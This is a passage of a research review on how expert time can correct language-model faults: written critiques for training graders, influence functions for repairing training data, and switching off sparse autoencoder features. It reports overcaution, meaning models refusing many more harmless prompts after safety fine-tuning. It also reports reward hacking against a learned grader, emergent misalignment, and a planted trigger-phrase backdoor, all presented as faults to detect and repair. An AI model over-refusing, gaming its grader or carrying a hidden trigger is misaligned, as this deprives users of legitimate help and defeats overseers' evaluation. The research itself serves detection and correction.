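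An automatic grader saves expert effort because reinforcement learning produces so many outputs. Qwen3-8B wrote 64 stories at every training step, or 32,000 in 500 steps. In the version with the least feedback, the expert graded 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 steps, about one for every 21 the model had written during those steps.

It was important to keep collecting feedback as the model trained. Ye and Benton restarted Qwen's training with graders saved from different rounds. The graders from the second and third rounds led to full recovery, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from feedback on the untrained model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but after several hundred steps the later graders agreed with the expert more.

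### Words, scores and the choice of samples

To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another grader for the story task on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as their largest text-trained version. The model over-optimised against this grader within 200 steps in every round. Updating the grader restored its agreement with the expert, but the agreement fell sharply again after a few hundred steps. With the text-trained grader, they trained for 800 steps between updates and recovered the full gap.

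The scores-only grader had less information than the other grader, and it also produced a number directly instead of writing an assessment first. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from whether the grader wrote an assessment.

A second comparison makes the critiques look more valuable. Ye and Benton showed the grader the expert's feedback on a story, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce such assessments without the feedback. Showing it only the critique worked as well as adding the score and the reasoning behind the score. Both versions recovered about 80% of the gap. Experts who write useful comments may therefore not need to choose precise scores.

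Ye and Benton also tried choosing samples by variance or disagreement, as some active-learning rules do, and neither did better than random choice. This supports the view that the content of the feedback can matter more than which outputs are chosen. One plausible reason is that a critique often states a standard that applies to many outputs, so the grader can learn the same standard from different stories. With thousands of samples, a random draw probably also covers most of the common faults. The result is weaker evidence about cases where an expert can judge only 50 answers or where a fault is rare.

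The number of samples required is a problem when expert time is limited. Fine-tuning the story grader on too few samples made it agree less with the expert than before, and it took somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples to overcome this. At five minutes each, even 3,000 critiques would take 250 hours. Knowing when to stop also requires expert judgements. Ye and Benton needed on the order of 1,000 samples to measure cleanly how well the grader and expert agreed. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even though agreement was still positive.

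The study is also limited because its expert was a language model, Claude Opus. It could write thousands of critiques from a fixed prompt, whereas a physician or lawyer would tire. Claude Opus also measured the outcome, so the results show only that the trained models did well by its judgment, which may differ from that of human readers. The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and results varied noticeably between runs on identical data.

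### Critiques written by people

Several other studies from 2026 use human critiques, mostly from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared two answers and explained their choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as graders often chose the right answer for reasons that didn't match the human ones, in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The researchers then rewarded a grader both for choosing correctly and for making the same main points as the human critique. For pairs without a human critique, they trained a second model to predict the reward for matching the critique.

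With the extra reward, their 7-billion-parameter grader did better on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 percentage points. They also used this grader to train another language model. Across four AI judges, that model's answers won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons against those of a model trained with a verdict-only grader.

Like Ye and Benton, they found that updating during training was important. When they left the model that predicted the extra reward fixed, it became less accurate because the grader's critiques changed as the grader learned. Updating the model required no new human work, because the answers being compared stayed the same and the researchers could check each new critique against the stored human one. In Ye and Benton's loop, the answers change, so updating requires more work from the expert.

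Wang, Liu and colleagues split each human explanation into separate reasons and rewarded a grader for giving the same ones, if it also made the right choice. A grader trained only on verdicts matched 21% of the human reasons, down from 25% before training. Training on reasons as well raised this to 37%. The verdict-only grader also developed a flaw, as the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. A language model later trained with the grader that had learned from reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% with the verdict-only grader.

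The benefit does not appear under every method. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran both approaches with 12,000 human critiques and, where the method allowed, 48,000 more pairs that had only a preference label. On Gemma3-12B, label-only training averaged 67.4% over seven benchmarks. The approach from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* averaged 67.2%, and the one from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* averaged 66.6%, though it could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, all three were within half a point of one another.

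Their own method reached 70.3% and 69.2% on the two models. It turns each human critique into a checklist of points that a good assessment should cover, and trains a helper model to write similar checklists for pairs without a critique. The helper then marks each point in the grader's assessment as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in these three groups, the quality of the assessment is

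q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An assessment that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The grader receives a reward of 0 for a wrong preference and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ sets the weight of the critique. When all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it gets the marked checklist, without the right answer, and tries again.

Almost all of the gain on Gemma depended on extending the critiques to other data. When Li and colleagues used the checklists only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the average fell to 67.4%, the same as with labels alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues similarly found that rewarding the grader's reasons only where a human critique existed did worse than ignoring the critiques.

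In the comparison that best isolates the value of critiques, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 pairs and their preference labels fixed and added human critiques to 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the pairs. Benchmark results and the quality of the grader's own critiques rose with each increase. Written critiques therefore improved the grader beyond what preference labels achieved alone, but none of these studies tested whether experts would have improved it more by spending the same time judging more pairs.

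### Training directly on text

A developer can also train the model directly on written feedback. An early example is the method in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024), which matched standard reinforcement learning on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question, receive a critique and try again. Simply rewarding both attempts taught it little about answering well the first time, so they tested two additions. Self-distillation trains the model to give the improved second answer on its first attempt, without a critique. Feedback modelling trains it to predict the critique.

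On a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 37% accuracy, self-distillation 80% and feedback modelling 88%. The differences were much smaller on a standard set of mathematics problems, where the three methods reached 53%, 55% and 57%. When Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both tasks. This agrees with Ye and Benton's finding that written feedback contains useful information beyond the score.

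However, the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some critiques may have supplied knowledge that the learner lacked. A human expert can do the same, for instance by naming the paper that the citation assistant should have cited. That comment corrects one answer, but a comment that explains how to tell whether a source supports a claim is likely to help with more questions.

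## The case for training data: finding and repairing the examples behind a fault

Correcting a model through its outputs leaves the data that caused the fault in place. The next model trained on that data will probably learn the same fault, and the developer will have to correct it again with more output feedback. If the citation assistant invents references because annotators preferred answers with neat references, an expert who repairs those preferences removes the cause for this model and any later one trained on the dataset.

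One training example can also affect many outputs, so a single repair may correct many of them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The records included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the other 21, so that 3 of the 4 remaining children had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. An expert judging outputs would have met these errors one at a time. When Koh and Liang traced one error back to the training data, they found that the 4 children had the most influence on it, each with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient. The cause was not apparent from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as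 a child.

The 4 records were all accurate. The fault came from the 20 missing ones, so the right repair was to add data. Data feedback therefore includes finding missing examples as well as wrong labels.

The weak point of this option is q, the chance that a judgement is both right and relevant, because an expert could use the whole budget repairing flawed examples that have nothing to do with the fault. The case for repairing training data therefore depends on a method that ranks the relevant examples first.

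### How an influence function works

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang took from statistics, estimate the effect from one trained model. They do this by first approximating how the model's parameters would change if one example had slightly more weight in training.

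Let z stand for an input with its label. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁; θ) + L(z₂; θ) + … + L(zₙ; θ)]

Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new parameters minimise R(θ) + ε L(z; θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters θ′ satisfy

∇R(θ′) + ε ∇L(z; θ′) = 0

Because ε is small, θ′ lies only a short distance Δ from θ̂. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂, and over the distance Δ it changes by approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Dropping the terms that are much smaller than ε leaves

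HΔ + ε ∇L(z; θ̂) = 0, and therefore Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

The last step converts this movement into a change in behaviour. Let f(θ) be any smooth measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular invented reference. Multiplying the gradient of f by Δ, and dividing by ε, gives

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

A positive influence means that giving z more weight would raise f. The inverse Hessian makes the influence larger in directions where changing the parameters barely raises the loss on the other examples. Deleting z means setting ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of deletion is the influence divided by −n.

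### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model predicts that checking x references takes θx minutes. The true rate is 2 minutes per reference. The training set has four records, and in the last one someone mistyped the time for checking 4 references as 0.5 minutes instead of 8.

With the loss ½(y − θx)², each record has gradient −x(y − θx) and second derivative x². The average loss is smallest at θ = Σxy/Σx² = 30/30 = 1, half the true rate. The Hessian is the average of x², or 30/4 = 7.5.

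| References x | Minutes y | Gradient at θ̂ = 1 | Influence on θ | Estimated change in θ after deletion | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 6 | −9 | 1.20 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14 | −1.87 | +0.47 | +1.00 |

For the last record, the influence is −14/7.5 = −1.87, and dividing by −4 gives +0.47. If the behaviour we measure is the predicted time for 5 references, f = 5θ, every influence is five times as large. The model currently predicts 5 minutes. The estimated prediction after deleting the faulty record is 7.3 minutes, while retraining without it would give 10.

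The ranking is right, since the faulty record is the only one whose deletion raises θ. The estimated size is wrong by more than half, because the formula describes a tiny change in a record's weight, and removing one record in four is a large change. The error shrinks when the record is one of many. The third record also has a large influence although nothing is wrong with it, which is a reason for a person to check influential examples before deleting them.

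The Hessian of a language model with billions of parameters is too large to write out. Koh and Liang approximate the product H⁻¹∇f once for each behaviour, then multiply it by the gradient of every training example. Later methods approximate the Hessian itself, but still need a lot of computation on large models. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss there curves upwards in every direction. These assumptions usually don't both hold for neural networks. Koh and Liang tested an image network with only 2,616 parameters that violated both, and the predicted and actual effects of deleting training examples still had a correlation of 0.86.

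### Checking old labels or buying new ones

Koh and Liang also simulated an expert who has time to check only some of the training data. They took 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and had a simulated checker go through the emails in ranked order, correcting every flipped label it reached. The ranking could not use test data, so it was based on each email's influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that email if it had not been trained on it. A mislabelled email tends to score highly because the other emails contradict its label.

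Over 40 repeats, this order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than a random order or one that put the emails with the highest training loss first. The one-parameter model shows a possible reason, since its faulty record has only 1.4 times the training loss of the third record but 2.4 times the influence on itself. However, the checker was a program that never made mistakes, and every check counted equally, no matter how hard the email was to judge.

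An expert could also spend that time labelling new examples. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared the two uses with a budget of 12,000 annotations, simulating each one by drawing from existing human labels, mostly from crowdworkers rather than experts. One plan labelled 12,000 examples once each. Another labelled 4,000 examples three times each and took the majority label. The third labelled 10,000 examples once each, trained a model on them, and used the remaining 2,000 annotations to add two labels to each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss. The table shows average scores across three models, or two for question answering.

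| Use of 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Logical inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 examples, then relabelling 1,000 | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Targeted relabelling beat new labels on every task, but by less than one point. The standard deviation between training runs of the same method was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so no single gain in the table is convincing. An automatic method that models which labels annotators tend to confuse did slightly better on the first two tasks, scoring 81.8 and 59.2 without any relabelling.

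Choosing the right examples mattered more than deciding to relabel. When Chen, Yu and Bowman relabelled random examples for one of the models, it did worse on all four tasks than with 12,000 single labels. Checking old data without a good ranking was therefore a poor use of the budget. Even ranking by loss was imprecise. On the sentiment task, 57% of the examples it selected had a wrong label, so nearly half of the relabelling confirmed labels that were already right.

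Repaired labels carried over to another model. When a large model chose the examples to repair and a smaller one trained on the repaired data, the smaller model scored at most half a point lower than when it chose the examples itself. This supports the claim that a repair to the data outlasts the model that prompted it, at least when the repair corrects labels.

### Automatic pruning and human review

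Later work often deletes the worst-ranked examples without having a person review them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied this to about 8,500 human choices between two summaries. They trained a small reward model, estimated each choice's average influence on the loss for 100 held-out choices, deleted the worst-ranked choices and retrained. The best result, a 1.5% gain after deleting 10% of the data, was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A ranking that took less computation because it replaced the Hessian with the identity matrix was no better than random deletion at finding harmful examples.

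The 100 held-out choices came from the same source as the training data, which would be a serious problem when repairing the citation fault. If most annotators rewarded neat references without looking them up, the few who did look them up would disagree with the held-out choices. Their judgements would appear harmful, and pruning could delete the best examples in the dataset. An expert could prevent this by judging the 100 held-out pairs instead of the training data. Those judgements would guide the ranking of all 8,500 examples. Neither author tested this use of expert time.

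Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, pruned 10% of a set of worked solutions to mathematics problems, choosing those that seemed both to help right answers least and to encourage wrong ones. A Llama model trained on the rest solved 81.1% of a set of school problems, compared with 77.2% after training on the full dataset and 78.4% after random pruning. On two harder sets of competition problems, random pruning produced most of the gain. The benefit also did not clearly transfer to another model. When a Qwen model was trained on the examples chosen with Llama, no pruning rule was consistently better than the alternatives. Each result came from a single training run.

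In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) did leave the final decision to people. They had 200 examples for training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. They first fitted a linear formula that predicts refusal from 75 sparse autoencoder features, then estimated how training on each example would change the formula's weights. The estimates revealed side effects. For instance, a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes, but also between refusal and questions about religious or ethnic groups.

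The method flagged examples that mainly affected features unrelated to their content. A human rater compared each flagged example with the features it affected and decided whether the example was misaligned. A second rater audited these decisions, with moderate agreement. The table shows how the model then performed on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, as judged by another language model.

| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused |
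|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| After automatic removal | 80.0% | 96% |
| After human review | 84.0% | 96% |

Human review kept nearly all the gain in refusals of harmful requests but reversed less than a third of the increase in refusals of harmless ones. The original model refused 4 of the 100 harmless prompts, and the model trained on all 200 examples refused 38. Training after human review lowered the number to 28, while training after automatic removal lowered it only to 36. This favours using the ranking to guide human review rather than to delete examples automatically. The evidence is thin because the gap of 4.5 points between the full dataset and human review amounts to nine prompts. Habibi and colleagues also ran only one training seed, did not compare their deletions with the same number of random ones, and did not time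 the raters.

### Ranking examples by a concept

Influence functions rank training examples by their estimated effect on a number that represents the behaviour, usually the loss on one test answer. The ranking therefore reflects everything in that answer, including its wording and asides. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

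Their method replaces the test answer with a direction v in the model's internal activity. The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature. If a(x) is the activity at one layer for input x, the new measure of behaviour is how far that activity points along v:

f_v(x) = vᵀ a(x)

Putting this into the influence function gives

concept influence of z = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂)

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which only changes whether high or low scores count as harmful. The input x still matters because it determines how the parameters affect the concept, but the exact words of an answer no longer define the target.

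They then simplify the formula in stages. Replacing H with the identity matrix, and ignoring how the parameters connect one input with another, leaves the product of v with the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activity. The difference between two activities can stand in for that gradient. The first is the activity when the model reads the training answer y, and the second is the activity for y′, the answer it would have written itself:

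projection difference = vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The simplest version drops the model's own answer:

vector filter = vᵀ a(x, y)

Suppose one training answer scores 3.0 along v and the model's own answer scores 2.8. For a second training answer, the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher, although it would teach the model little. Ranking by projection difference reverses the order, because the difference is 0.2 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

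Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures leave out the work of computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. All four are machine time.

The main experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers used four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture, ranked the examples, removed those ranked highest or lowest, and retrained. A language model then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil".

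Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the score substantially on all four datasets, and concept influence did better than ordinary influence functions on each. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on everything. With the insecure code, the full dataset gave a score near 1, and the selected part gave about ten times that. The fast methods did well on the opinions and the medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics, where a wrong sum does not look evil even if training on many of them makes the model more evil.

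Kowal and colleagues also tried OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its harm score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest raised the instruction score to 67 as well, but the harm score only to 0.8. Part of this difference in harm may come from less training, since the model scored about 0.5 before fine-tuning, but the smaller dataset improved instruction following just as much.

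In these tests, no expert read any training examples. The human effort went into defining the concept, and nobody measured how long that took. In the formula for the return on an expert budget, the setup S takes nearly all the expert time, and one definition then ranks the whole dataset. This is the most favourable result for data feedback when experts are scarce, but an error in the definition affects every example. For the citation assistant, a direction that responds to references in general would mark good answers for removal along with bad ones. One direction may also be too few, because the error probes of Chen, Quan and colleagues did not carry over from one field of a reference to another.

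The expert may not always have to name the concept in advance. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues gave a 33-million-parameter model a hidden fault that appeared only after a trigger phrase. They compared the model's features before and after it learned the fault, and picked out the new ones without using knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training examples by these features separated the planted examples from the rest with an average precision of about 0.95. A planted fault with its own trigger is probably much easier to isolate than a habit such as inventing references.

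### Whether the top-ranked examples are the cause

To test an influence function properly, researchers need to know which training examples taught the model something. To establish this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one language model on the full text and another without the sentences that contained a particular property. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top for those questions.

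The results depended heavily on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. The best figure was 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country, so an expert reading them would find about one directly relevant example in three at best.

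Some of the misses were still useful. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is right and "herself" is wrong. Many others were only superficially similar. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about 66% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned just one of its two names, and some were fragments such as a city followed by a date. A standard word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly, which no influence function did. But it did worse on facts and on two of the other patterns.

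These figures also come from a favourable setup, in which Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on a right answer and on a nearly identical wrong one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, ranking by influence on the right answer alone was not enough. An expert could supply such pairs for the citation fault by placing the correct reference beside the invented one. This takes about as long as correcting an output and might make the search through the data much more precise.

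If an expert sees only the top examples from one ranking, the choice of attribution method also determines much of what the expert can find. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single approach may give an incomplete view of which data mattered. Kowal and colleagues' results are consistent with this warning. Outside the medical data, the scores from ordinary influence functions and concept influence had a correlation of only about 0.4.

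### Faults with many causes

An influence function estimates the effect of one example at a time, but many faults come from groups of examples. If the faulty record in the one-parameter model appears twice, the best θ is 0.70. The formula predicts that deleting one copy will raise θ by 0.20 and deleting both will raise it by 0.40. The actual rise is 0.30 for one copy and 1.30 for both, because a remaining copy keeps pulling θ down. Thousands of similar preferences for neat references could mask one another's influence in the same way. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole groups as an open question.

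Kowal and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to sort training examples by subject, and deleted whole groups with high influence. One practical option is for an expert to review such groups by name, with a few examples of each, so that one judgement covers hundreds of examples. Retraining is still the only reliable way to check what a deletion did.

Some faults may not come from any group of examples small enough to delete. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the affected facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. Their filters missed some phrasings, but the models could also guess from related text. Invented citations may be similar. A model can learn what a reference looks like from millions of genuine ones, then produce the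 same form when it has no paper to cite. None of those examples is wrong, and deleting them would also damage the model's ability to cite real papers.

Rewriting the examples may work better than deleting or reweighting them. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models admit that a question has no reliable answer, which is close to what the citation assistant needs to learn. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the selected examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. When the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with admissions that no reliable answer exists, the models declined unanswerable questions much more often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, so the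 influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though deleting those examples achieved little.

In a second test, on refusing harmful requests, rewriting the answers to the examples ranked as most helpful raised the model's safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples left it at about 0.80. But the model did worse on a test of needless refusals, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25. An assistant corrected in this way might stop inventing papers but also decline to cite papers it knows, so the expert would have to decide for each question whether a good source exists. Luo and colleagues took their replacement answers from templates and had no expert make that decision. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, 2.5% would mean 2,500 such decisions.

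## The case for components: experts switching off internal features

Thousands of training examples can contribute to a fault that the trained model produces through a few components. Chen, Quan and colleagues, for instance, corrected some wrong titles by switching off a tiny share of a model's neurons. An expert who judges components doesn't have to trace the examples behind them, and each judgement applies to every input for which the model uses the component, including inputs nobody has collected yet. The average improvement per correct judgement, v, can therefore be far larger than for a judgement of a single answer or training example.

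Component feedback can also work when the outputs and training labels contain no errors to correct. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier that relies only on gender gets all of these examples right, so an expert who checks its outputs or the labels on this data finds no mistakes. Biographies of male nurses would expose the fault, but the developer may not have any. An expert who looks inside the classifier can see that it responds to "she" and "husband", and knows without further labels that these words don't make someone a nurse.

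### Sparse autoencoder features

This only works if the components make sense to a person, so researchers often prefer sparse autoencoder features to single neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write a model's activity as a sum of such features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one place for one token (a word or part of a word). Each v is the fixed direction of a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active on this token. The term b is the same for every token, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

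If x̂ stands for everything on the right except ε, training the autoencoder minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In one layer of the model that Marks and colleagues studied, an average of 61 of about 33,000 features were active on a token. The autoencoder isn't given concepts to look for, so a person has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Ablating feature 2 means subtracting f₂v₂ from x and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

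### Choosing which features to show

An expert can examine only a small share of these features. The usual selection signal is each feature's estimated effect on the output. If m measures the output, for example as the loss on the correct label, the effect of ablating a feature is

effect = m(with f set to 0) − m(with f unchanged)

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. A faster method takes the gradient of m at the current f and assumes that this slope stays the same all the way down to zero:

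estimated effect = (slope of m at the current f) × (0 − f)

The model can compute the slopes for many features at once. The estimate is poor when the slope changes a lot as the feature goes to zero, which happens when a classifier is already confident. Suppose the probability of "nurse" is 1/(1 + e^−f) and f = 3. The probability is then 95% and the loss is 0.05. Setting f to 0 lowers the probability to 50% and raises the loss to 0.69, so the true effect is 0.64. But the slope at f = 3 is only −0.047, and multiplying it by the change in f, −3, gives an estimate of 0.14. A feature that drives the prediction could therefore be left off the expert's list.

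Marks and colleagues found that the fast method was accurate for most features but underestimated the effect in some early parts of the model. They therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between zero and the current value. In the example, this gives 0.71, much closer to the true effect.

### The SHIFT experiment

Marks and colleagues used these estimates in a method called SHIFT, in which a person removes the features that a classifier should not use:

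1. The developer estimates each feature's effect on the classifier's performance on its own training data.
2. A person inspects every feature whose effect exceeds a threshold, and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
3. The developer ablates the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, the developer retrains the classifier on the same data, with those features still switched off.

They tested it on the professor and nurse problem, using real biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios. A simple linear classifier read the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The classifier was trained only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

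The threshold left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages of general text where it was most active and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They built a similar screen for outside raters, which shaded each token more darkly the more active the feature was. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In total, they removed 55 features and kept 12.

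| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Correct profession, worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Limited to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
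| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the original classifier's reliance on it. With retraining, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced labels, which SHIFT never used. The human judgements were also at least as good as an automatic choice of features. When the researchers instead used balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, overall accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst-served group was lower.

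The researchers tried the same procedure with neurons and gave up, because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron, for example, responded positively to tokens that start with a capital letter and negatively to many others with no common theme. Even when the researchers used balanced labels to choose the neurons, removing 55 of them achieved much less than SHIFT. In a separate test, machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential components for this task from 0 to 100, giving features an average of 81.5 and neurons 36.0.

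For the keyword comparison, the researchers listed 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a classifier that could use only how closely a biography's internal representation matched each word. Writing such a list probably takes an expert a few minutes and doesn't require inspecting features, yet the classifier achieved most of the improvement that SHIFT did before retraining. SHIFT was still about 5 points better, and about 10 points better with retraining.

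### Judges who did not design the experiment

The researchers inspected the features in SHIFT themselves. They had built the dataset around gender, so they knew which cue to look for, but the method is meant to find cues that nobody anticipated. Earlier experiments with other judges partly address this objection.

In *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020), researchers used crowdworkers' answers to decide which features of small text classifiers to disable. Each classifier had 30 features, which responded to phrases of two to four words. A word cloud showed the phrases that activated a feature, with those that activated it more strongly in larger type. In the main experiments, ten workers chose which class each cloud belonged to, or answered that it could be either. If the majority disagreed with how the classifier used the feature, the researchers switched it off and retrained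 the last layer on the original data. This took 300 answers per classifier.

In a feasibility study on restaurant reviews, the workers' ratings matched the features' real usefulness. Disabling the ten features they rated lowest slightly improved the classifier, while disabling the ten they rated highest made it much worse. The second experiment used classifiers that distinguished surgeons from nurses and made different errors for men and women. After the researchers used the workers' answers to disable about 11 features, one measure of the gender gap in errors fell from 0.250 to 0.163 and another from 0.338 to 0.149.

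A third experiment tested classifiers on text from a new source. The classifiers had learned to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly from the names of people who posted in the newsgroups. After the researchers disabled about 14 features, the score on similar posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but the score on religious web pages rose from 0.731 to 0.799. Output feedback on the original posts would probably miss this kind of gain, because the names did predict the answers there.

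The method failed on abusive language. The classifiers tended to treat texts about women as abusive, and disabling the features that the workers rejected increased this bias. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, so the workers had correctly judged them relevant to abuse. One annotator then rejected every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30, which reduced the bias on most measures but lowered the classifiers' scores by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another. When a single component combines a wanted cue with an unwanted one, even a careful judge can only keep both or remove both. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such cues and do so better than neurons, but a clean separation isn't guaranteed.

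Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, made the judge's task easier by naming the components in advance. Their method takes a trained image model and adds a layer that scores each image for concepts such as "stripes" or "whiskers". A simple classifier then predicts the answer from these scores alone, so its weights show which concepts it relies on. To remove a concept from a class, a user sets the concept's weight for that class to zero.

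Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, edited nine such models. One was trained on images of keyboards that all contained a cat, then tested on images of keyboards without cats. For each model the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They did not see the model's accuracy until the end. On average they removed 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per model.

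| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts removed at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts removed by volunteers | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed one by one, using test accuracy | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images from the test setting | 82.4% |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, but only 8 improved every model. Removing random concepts did slight harm, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. This is also one of the few results for any of the three options that includes a time per correction. That time was 34 seconds, excluding the instructions and the work of building the concept layer. The cues were everyday objects, which anyone could recognise as irrelevant.

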